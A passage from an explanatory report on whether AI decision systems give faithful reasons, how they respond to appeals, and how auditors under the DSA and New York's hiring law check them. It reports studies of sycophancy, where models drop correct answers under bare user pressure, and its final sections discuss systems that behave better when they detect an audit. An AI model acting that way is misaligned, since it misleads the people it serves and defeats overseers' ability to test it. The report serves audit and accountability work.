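Before training, the smaller model answered yes in almost every case. With training, it learned to distinguish the cases, especially for the Reddit disputes. The larger model rarely raised a false alarm, but even after training it missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had swayed it. Its probabilities were more accurate than its yes-or-no answers, so a developer could catch some of the missed cases by lowering the probability required for a yes.

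The trained models also did well on new CHIVE claims, including claims from simulated conversations of a kind they had not seen in training. The researchers compared them with Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. They scored each model by how often it ranked a true claim above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus on every set. On claims whose causes were vague, the smaller model scored slightly higher than Opus (0.848 versus 0.822).

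However, someone who receives a decision usually wants to be told the reason, and cannot supply a list of edits for the model to assess. When the researchers trained the models to write explanations in their own words, the larger model improved from 59% to 68% at correctly stating whether a cue had determined its answer, but the smaller one did not improve. The explanations tended to be confident, specific and wrong. On new investigations, they helped weak models predict what an edit would do but misled strong ones.

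This is a serious problem for statements of reasons. An experienced adviser who read the applicant's file might suspect that the parents' association had affected the decision, then drop the idea because the letter detailed a different reason. For now, an employer would do better to let the adviser propose possible causes and have the trained model assess them, or to rerun the decision without each one. Rerunning the decision is more reliable and usually feasible.

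### Whether the model knows something outsiders don't

A trained model might predict its own behaviour because it has some access to its own workings, or only because it was trained on many examples of that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 on the same data about Qwen, and then on the same data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original behaviour, similar to the second term in *Introspective Coupling*, didn't improve the predictions.

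These results are in tension with those of Guo and colleagues, whose model described itself better than a copy trained to describe it. The training method may partly explain the difference. Karvonen and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of additional weights. Guo and colleagues mostly trained the whole model, and when they tried LoRA, the effect appeared only when they added more weights than were used for CHIVE. CHIVE's questions are also far more varied, so a model might need more training before any self-knowledge made a difference.

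If a model has no special access to its own reasons, people who want to challenge it would not have to rely on the vendor for explanations. An independent body could train its own model on records of the institution's decisions and get explanations just as accurate.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether software that reads a model's internal activity helps to find the model's reasons. It did not improve Claude Opus 4.8's predictions of which edits would change Gemma's behaviour. Opus scored 0.814 when it read only the conversation. It scored 0.810 with a tool that answers questions about the activity, 0.808 with one that describes the activity in words, and 0.812 with one that breaks it down into labelled features. The tools usually picked up both the feature and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Among claims where the feature did cause the behaviour, the second tool's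 descriptions stated this explicitly for only 0.6%.

These tools have helped researchers find hidden habits deliberately trained into a model, because such a habit shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary decision, the cause is already in the claimant's file, along with many other things. This evidence suggests that an agency trying to learn why its model refused a claimant would do as well by reading the file carefully as by buying such a tool.

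### Real decisions and published rules

The models in these four studies learned from exam questions, tweets, headlines, Reddit disputes and conversations with chatbots. Decisions about benefits, credit or moderation differ because the files are longer and contain more possible reasons, and because a rule determines which reasons count.

The moderation study by Majumdar and colleagues came closer to this. After each decision, they asked the model for a two- or three-sentence explanation and the exact policy wording it had relied on. With the quotation, a user can check that the clause exists and argue that it doesn't cover her post. But the model chose the quotation after deciding, so it could have quoted a clause that fit the decision but hadn't influenced it.

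Models are commonly given the policy as part of their input, so a platform could test whether the clause a model cites affected its decision. Suppose a model labels a resident's complaint about the bus timetable as rude and quotes the policy's phrase "crude language". The platform could delete that phrase from the policy and run the model again. If the label disappeared, the clause had made a difference. The platform could then restore the phrase and add a statement that complaints about public services have a constructive purpose. If this also removed the label, the resident would know to argue that the complaint was constructive. Repeating such experiments over thousands of posts would provide training data for reasons that are both faithful and tied to a published rule.

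An unchanged verdict would be weaker evidence than a changed one, for two reasons. Clauses overlap, so deleting one may leave the verdict unchanged because another is enough to support it. A model may also have learned a rule during training, as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner may have, and continue to apply it after someone deletes it from the prompt.

*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests whether models can reason from a platform's rules. Its 2,166 cases combine images with text and draw on 93 rules from public policies and 92 relations between those rules. The models often recognised what was in a post but failed to reason correctly from it. They did worst at working out how the rules relate, judging whether the evidence was sufficient, and changing the outcome once someone supplied missing context. The last weakness matters for appeals, because someone who explains her photograph is relying on the model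 to take that context into account.

### Good objections and mere pressure

A model that reviews appeals should change its answer when a mother writes that a removed photograph shows her feeding her daughter, because she has given a reason to restore it. It should not change its answer for a spammer who only replies "Are you sure?", because he has given no reason. Researchers call a model's tendency to give in to users sycophancy, and most studies of it measure only how often a model abandons a correct answer.

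*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at 13 points in the training of five model families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every model with further training did. If the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up answers they held firmly as often as ones they held loosely. Developers therefore seem to introduce the problem when they turn a model into an assistant, which gives some hope that they can train it away.

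Training a model to resist pressure may also make it less responsive to evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how four small models responded to pressure and to evidence. Llama 3.1 abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers when a user merely proposed a wrong one, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when the user supplied a relevant note. After it was trained to resist pressure, it gave way 32.9 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when shown evidence. Training on pressure and evidence together worked better, though each model still failed to improve in both respects on at least one of the four question sets.

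Ma and colleagues also presented the same note as the user's opinion by beginning it with "I think". On average, every model corrected fewer mistakes, and Llama 3.1's correction rate fell to 53.9%. Some caution about unsupported claims is sensible, but people who appeal without a lawyer tend to write this way. A platform could reduce the effect by asking for documents separately and giving them to the model as documents.

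Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models a suggested answer to a question, which was correct in half of the cases. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also hardly distinguished between the user and the textbook. (Its caution might serve a platform well, since anyone can type "according to a textbook".)

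The same study suggests that the models give too much weight to a user's claim as evidence. They deferred to users about as often when Shapira and colleagues told them that only an independent grader would see the answer, so a tendency to please the user does not seem to be the main cause. Instructions not to be sycophantic made the models less responsive to good sources as well as to users. In *SWAY* (2026), such an instruction made a Llama model more sycophantic and made two Claude models disagree with users more. The study points out that a model that ignored users completely would score well on sycophancy.

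Models may respond better to objections when they have more room to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small models exam questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before settling on an answer, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The objection gave no information about whether the answer was right, so the benefit must have come from the model checking its own work.

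Whether such objections improve accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with room to reason, this limit is about 76%. Suppose a platform's reviewing model had the same rates, and 1,000 users clicked "request review" on decisions of which 95% were right. The model would correct about 22 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly reverse about 129 of the 950 good decisions. An appeal form with no space for an explanation would therefore do more harm than good here, unless the people who appealed were mostly those with a good case.

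These experiments all test challenges to the model's answer, but someone who appeals often disputes its reason. Suppose the employer trains its model by the common recipe, and the model correctly reports that another applicant would have got an interview if he had no employment gap. He replies that he was caring for his father, and the employer's rule excuses gaps of that kind. The training data showed what happens when a gap is removed from a CV but not when it is explained, so the model may still reject him even though he has answered the reason it gave.

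Before using the model, an employer could check whether it changes its decisions in response to good answers rather than mere pushback. The employer could rerun the model on a large sample of rejected applications, adding to each a good answer to the stated reason, an irrelevant remark of the same length, or a bare demand to reconsider. The good answers should change the result far more often than the other two. If they don't, the employer could train the model on all three kinds of reply. The results of Ma and colleagues suggest that it would then have to check that the model hadn't become better at resisting pressure by becoming less responsive to good answers as well.

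## How to audit reasons and appeals

The employer could run all of these tests on its own model, but the people it rejected would have to trust its account of the results. An outside auditor could check the decisions, the letters and the appeals together. Suppose a state agency uses a language model to decide benefit claims, sends everyone it refuses a letter explaining why, and has staff review the appeals. Last year it refused 10,000 claims.

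### An audit in six steps

| Step | What the auditor needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw a random sample of refusals | A complete log of decisions | Nothing yet, but it lets her apply later results to all the refusals |
| 2. Check each letter against the file and the published rule | The letters, the case files and the rule | How many letters state true facts and a permitted ground |
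| 3. Rerun decisions with the stated factor changed | The same version of the model, with its full instructions and inputs | How many stated reasons made a difference |
| 4. Submit matched appeals with sound and unsound grounds | Permission to file test appeals on copies of real cases | Whether a good argument changes the result |
| 5. Have independent reviewers decide a sample again, without seeing the first result | All the evidence in each case | The error rate |
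| 6. Trace what the agency did after reversing decisions | Records of changes to the rule, the instructions and the model | Whether the agency corrects the causes of its mistakes |

The auditor should draw the sample herself after the year has ended, so that the agency can't tidy up the files in advance. The agency could still make itself look better by keeping awkward cases out of the log, for instance by recording a claim as "withdrawn" when the software closed it because a form was missing. To catch this, she can compare the log with the number of claims received and the number of people paid.

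She then reads each letter beside the file. If the agency wrote that a claimant resigned without good cause, but the transcript records that her employer had cut her pay by a third, the letter fails. An agency can pass this step most easily by being vague, because "you did not meet the eligibility criteria" contains no fact to check against the file. The auditor should therefore also fail any letter that doesn't give both a fact and a clause of the rule.

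An accurate letter may still give a reason that made no difference, so she reruns the decision with the stated fact changed, as the employer did with the employment gap. The agency could pass this test by citing something that always makes a difference but explains nothing, such as "your overall assessment was too low", so she should accept only reasons about the claimant's own circumstances. She should also change a few facts that the letter leaves out, in case the agency gave one real reason and omitted another.

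As an example of matched appeals, suppose the agency refuses late claims unless the claimant was in hospital at the deadline. The auditor copies 200 refused claims and writes an appeal for each, similar in length and tone, with a hospital letter attached. In 100 of them, chosen at random, the hospital stay covers the deadline, and in the other 100 it ended months earlier. If staff grant 70 of the sound appeals and 20 of the unsound ones, the gap of 50 percentage points measures how much the argument affected the decisions. An agency that granted every appeal with a hospital letter would reverse many decisions, but its gap would be zero.

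The agency could do well on this test by recognising the auditor's appeals and taking special care over them, so the staff who decide appeals should not know which ones are tests. The head of the agency, however, has to agree to the test, because it involves invented documents and takes up staff time. The agency could also do well just because auditors write clearly, so some of the test appeals should use the broken English of many real ones.

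The independent reviewers need the same evidence the agency had, and sometimes more. If nobody asked a claimant why she resigned, her file won't mention that her pay was cut, and a careful reviewer will agree with the refusal. The auditor should therefore contact some of the claimants. If the agency trained the reviewers in its own unpublished guidance, they would repeat its mistakes, and the agency could get a good result it didn't deserve. Two reviewers should decide each case separately. Where they disagree, the rule may not settle the matter, as with the complaint about the bus timetable. The auditor should report those cases apart from clear errors.

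Finally, suppose 30 of last year's reversals involved the same mistake, in which the model treated people who left after a pay cut as having resigned for no reason. The agency may have changed the model's instructions many times without any effect, so the auditor can rerun the old cases under the new instructions to see whether the model still makes the mistake. She should also check whether the agency reopened the claims of people who were refused for the same reason but never appealed.

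### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 2% of them appeal, and it reverses half of those 200 refusals. These figures don't show how many of the 10,000 refusals were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random selection of those refused, and most people who were wrongly refused may never appeal. It would be a mistake to conclude that half the refusals were wrong, as a journalist might, or that only 100 of them (1%) were, as the agency might.

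The auditor's reviewers look at 400 refusals chosen at random and find that 32 of them, or 8%, were wrong. This implies about 800 errors among the 10,000. The usual approximate 95% interval for a share *p* in a sample of *n* is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which here is 8% ± 2.7%, or roughly 5% to 11%. Even at the bottom of that range there would be more than 500 errors, and the appeals would have revealed fewer than one in five of them.

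The reversal rate can also change when the error rate doesn't. If the agency made appealing so difficult that only 50 people with excellent cases persisted, and 45 of them won, the reversal rate would rise from 50% to 90%. If it told staff to reject every appeal, the rate would fall to zero. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms have reversed nearly 50 million decisions under the DSA. That total could also change without any change in how often platforms make mistakes.

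Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise 90% of wrong refusals but also mark 3% of correct ones as wrong. If *o* is the share they mark as wrong, *s* the share of real errors they recognise and *f* their rate of false alarms, the true error rate is

(*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 5.7%.

The estimate falls from 800 errors to about 575. The auditor can estimate *s* and *f* by including cases whose correct answer is undisputed, though reviewers will probably find these easier than the rest.

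A sample of 400 is also too small to measure error rates in small groups. If it includes 40 people who speak little English, and the reviewers find three errors among them, the error rate for that group could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. To find out whether the agency treats them worse, the auditor would have to sample many more of them. Appeals remain useful because someone who appeals may explain a kind of mistake that no reviewer would have thought to look for.

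### What the DSA's auditors check

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation that applies. These audits cover statements of reasons and complaints, so in principle they could include most of the steps above.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the ten months to the end of June 2025. To check X's statements of reasons, BDO questioned the company and inspected its templates, which it judged clear and specific by a benchmark that X had supplied. It confirmed that software chooses and fills in the template to match the moderation decision, and that the notice it inspected contained the required elements, including the facts relied on and an explanation of why the content broke the rule.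 BDO gave a positive opinion.

None of the checks that BDO lists compares the stated reason with the post. If X removed a breastfeeding photograph and told the mother that it was pornography, her notice could still pass, because it could contain a fact, a clause and an explanation. The auditor would have established that X gives reasons without checking whether they are true.

The checks on complaints have a similar gap. The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints diligently and not arbitrarily. For complaints that succeeded, BDO confirmed that X had recorded its grounds for reversing the decision, restored the content or account on time, and told the user. BDO lists no check of whether X was right to reject the others, although the users X treated badly are probably among those whose complaints it rejected. BDO also confirmed that a qualified member of staff had made each complaint decision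 it inspected, but a reviewer who approves the software's decision in five seconds could meet that standard.

BDO found that no user had taken a dispute with X to an out-of-court body during the period, so it had no cases to test. It examined X's procedure on paper and gave a positive opinion with comments. (Many passages in the published report are blacked out, and the appendix on sampling gives no sample sizes, so BDO may have done more than a reader can see.)

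Other auditors seem to find similar faults. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports, some of them on platforms that KPMG's own network audits. Many statements of reasons arrived late or lacked the legal ground, the role of automation or the ways to appeal. Negative opinions on the basic duty to give reasons fell from 26% in the first year to 5% in the second, but those on the duty to tell people the outcome of their complaints rose from 15% to 24%, mostly because of delays. Audits can clearly make platforms send more complete notices, which helps people who would otherwise get none, but a platform could make all of these improvements without giving more faithful reasons.

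*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the first 19 audits and found that most relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents. Few auditors systematically compared a platform's transparency report with its entries in the public database. Outside researchers have made this comparison using only public data. Trujillo and colleagues found that the two sources differed by millions of decisions, and *From Reports to Reality* (2025) tested Instagram's data for consistency. Some auditors did find substantive gaps. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, objected that the company's transparency report omitted the grounds for users' complaints and the error rates of its automated systems.

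The overall results are hard to interpret because a platform's score depends partly on how the opinions are counted. In the first year, Wikipedia was the only platform that met every obligation that applied to it, 77 in total. In the second year, it had the highest share of negative opinions, according to KPMG. This may be partly because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion for every obligation in the article.

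### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects applicants of each sex and race, or scores them above the median, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

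An employer can pass such an audit while giving every applicant a false reason. Suppose 40 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women are parents, and the tool rejects all the parents and selects half of everyone else. It selects 30 men and 30 women, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. These figures would not show that the employer's model rejected the woman over the parents' association, while the letter gave her employment gap as the reason.

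The audits are also weak evidence about the bias they are supposed to measure. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 that they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated a group's lowest and highest possible selection rates on the assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to it. If the tool selected *k* of the group's *m* known applicants, and *x* applicants have missing data, the true rate lies between

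*k*/(*m* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*)/(*m* + *x*).

In the example with 40 of 100 women selected, suppose that 20 more applicants have missing data and that all of them are women. The women's selection rate would be between 33%, if none of the 20 were selected, and 50%, if all were. Their impact ratio would be between 0.67 and 1. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants were distributed like the others, the figure was 28%.

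Under the law, an auditor may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. Some audits used applicant scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats people.

Most employers have published no audit. Gerchick and colleagues report that *Null Compliance* (2024), the first study of how employers responded to the law, found just 13 audit reports. Its title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors such as human judgment. An employer that decides its recruiters are in charge can therefore publish nothing, and an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law.

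In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. This audit comes closer than the bias audits to testing whether people can complain. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 possible problems, while the department had found one.

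Both methods would suit an audit of appeals. The test calls were a cheap way to check whether a complaint arrived, but they didn't measure whether anybody dealt with it properly. The second review is more instructive because it repeated the department's work, and without it the department could have reported a compliance rate of 97%.

A more basic obstacle to auditing public agencies is that auditors may not know which AI systems the agencies use, and so can't sample those systems' decisions. In August, City & State (2026) reported that another state audit had criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

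### Who chooses the auditor

The DSA has fairly strict rules on auditor independence. As Zornetta explains, an auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and few firms are qualified to do the work. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

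*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI, which audited X, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced the wider risks of its service, such as risks to fundamental rights. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the European Commission's unfinished investigation of the same matters, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold opinions in many cases where the Commission is investigating, and it withheld opinions on ten of X's obligations.

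X may have had other reasons for the change, and replacing auditors now and then can keep them from becoming too friendly with a client. But other auditors will have noticed that the most critical firm lost the work. Albert adds that a British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence in a case unrelated to X.

BDO said that it could not see the evidence behind the Commission's proceedings and so could not design adequate tests. This seems a poor reason to give no opinion. An auditor could describe what it tested and found, and add that the Commission might have evidence it hasn't seen. Without that, the public loses the auditor's opinion on the obligations that a platform is most likely to have broken.

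According to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), platforms also defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance, and X's management confirmed that it was responsible for developing them. The equivalent would be letting the agency decide how many false letters were acceptable.

It would be better if a regulator chose the auditor, set the tests and charged the institution for the cost. Even then, someone should occasionally repeat a small part of the auditor's work, as the Comptroller did with the city's reviews. If a regulator re-examined 50 of the 400 refusals and found many errors that the auditor had missed, it would have good reason to distrust the rest of the audit.

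### What the auditor can see

An institution may give the auditor only a query interface, through which she sends inputs to the model and receives its decisions. If she also has the case files, she can rerun decisions with one fact changed. But she can't confirm that the interface uses the same model, instructions and retrieved documents as the institution's real decisions. She also can't draw a random sample of past decisions or find out how staff handled appeals.

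With the logs, an auditor can check both reasons and appeals. A good log contains the full input to each decision, the model's version and output, and what any human reviewer saw and changed. It should also record how long the reviewer had the case open, which would help show whether they examined it or only signed off on it.

Access to the model's parameters helps an auditor less than one might expect. As described earlier, tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions of which edits would change its behaviour. A copy of the model is useful mainly because the auditor can run it on her own computers, where the agency cannot watch her tests or substitute a better-behaved version. If a vendor runs the model, the agency's contract should give the auditor a copy and require the vendor to keep old versions, because without them nobody can rerun past decisions.

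Case files contain medical records and other private information, so the auditor must keep them confidential. Confidentiality is a reason to choose and supervise her carefully, but not to deny her the files. Article 37 of the DSA already requires platforms to give auditors the data they need, and provides that confidentiality must not hinder the audit. The law's access rules alone therefore don't explain the shallow checks in the DSA audits.

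### Updates, and systems that behave differently under test

An audit may describe a system that has since changed. BDO warns that digital services change quickly and that its findings may not hold for later periods. Its audit of X covered a period that began in August 2024, and the platforms published that round of reports in late November 2025, when some of the conduct covered was 15 months old. The New York audits often don't identify the version of the tool, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Both practices make it hard to tell whether a tool has changed.

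The European Commission's rules require each DSA audit to begin no later than where the previous one ended, so that no period goes unexamined. But the public learns the results long afterwards. The audited period for X ended on 30 June 2025, and BDO gave no negative opinion on any obligation it assessed, including the duty to file statements of reasons in the public database. Yet X, as mentioned earlier, filed almost none for the next 56 days. (The Commission changed the database's format that July, which may be part of the explanation.)

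The benefits agency's auditor could spread her sample over the year and review about 33 refusals a month. At an error rate of 8%, she would expect two or three errors each month, which is too few to reveal a small change, but ten errors in the month after an update would be a clear warning. She could also rerun a fixed set of old cases whenever the agency changes the model or its instructions. The agency should not see these cases, because it could adjust the system to handle them correctly without fixing similar ones.

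A system may also behave well only while someone is testing it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less until it was over. An institution could do the same by sending an auditor's queries to a more careful model. A language model might also behave better during an audit without anyone intending it, if the test cases look artificial and the model responds to that.

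Replaying real cases can help auditors find out whether a system behaves differently when audited. Suppose the log shows that the model refused 300 of 1,000 claims in March. If the auditor resubmits the same 1,000 files and the model refuses only 220, the difference is much too large to be chance. The cause could be an update, a different setting or a system that detects audits, and the agency would have to explain which. If the replay runs on the auditor's own computers, the system could treat the files differently only by detecting something about the files themselves.

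Staff may also read appeals more carefully for a month if they know that an auditor has arrived. The auditor can compare their decisions with those they made before the agency announced the audit, and can spread her test appeals over several months among the ordinary ones. If staff spend 12 minutes on each test appeal and two minutes on each ordinary one, they have probably worked out which ones are tests.
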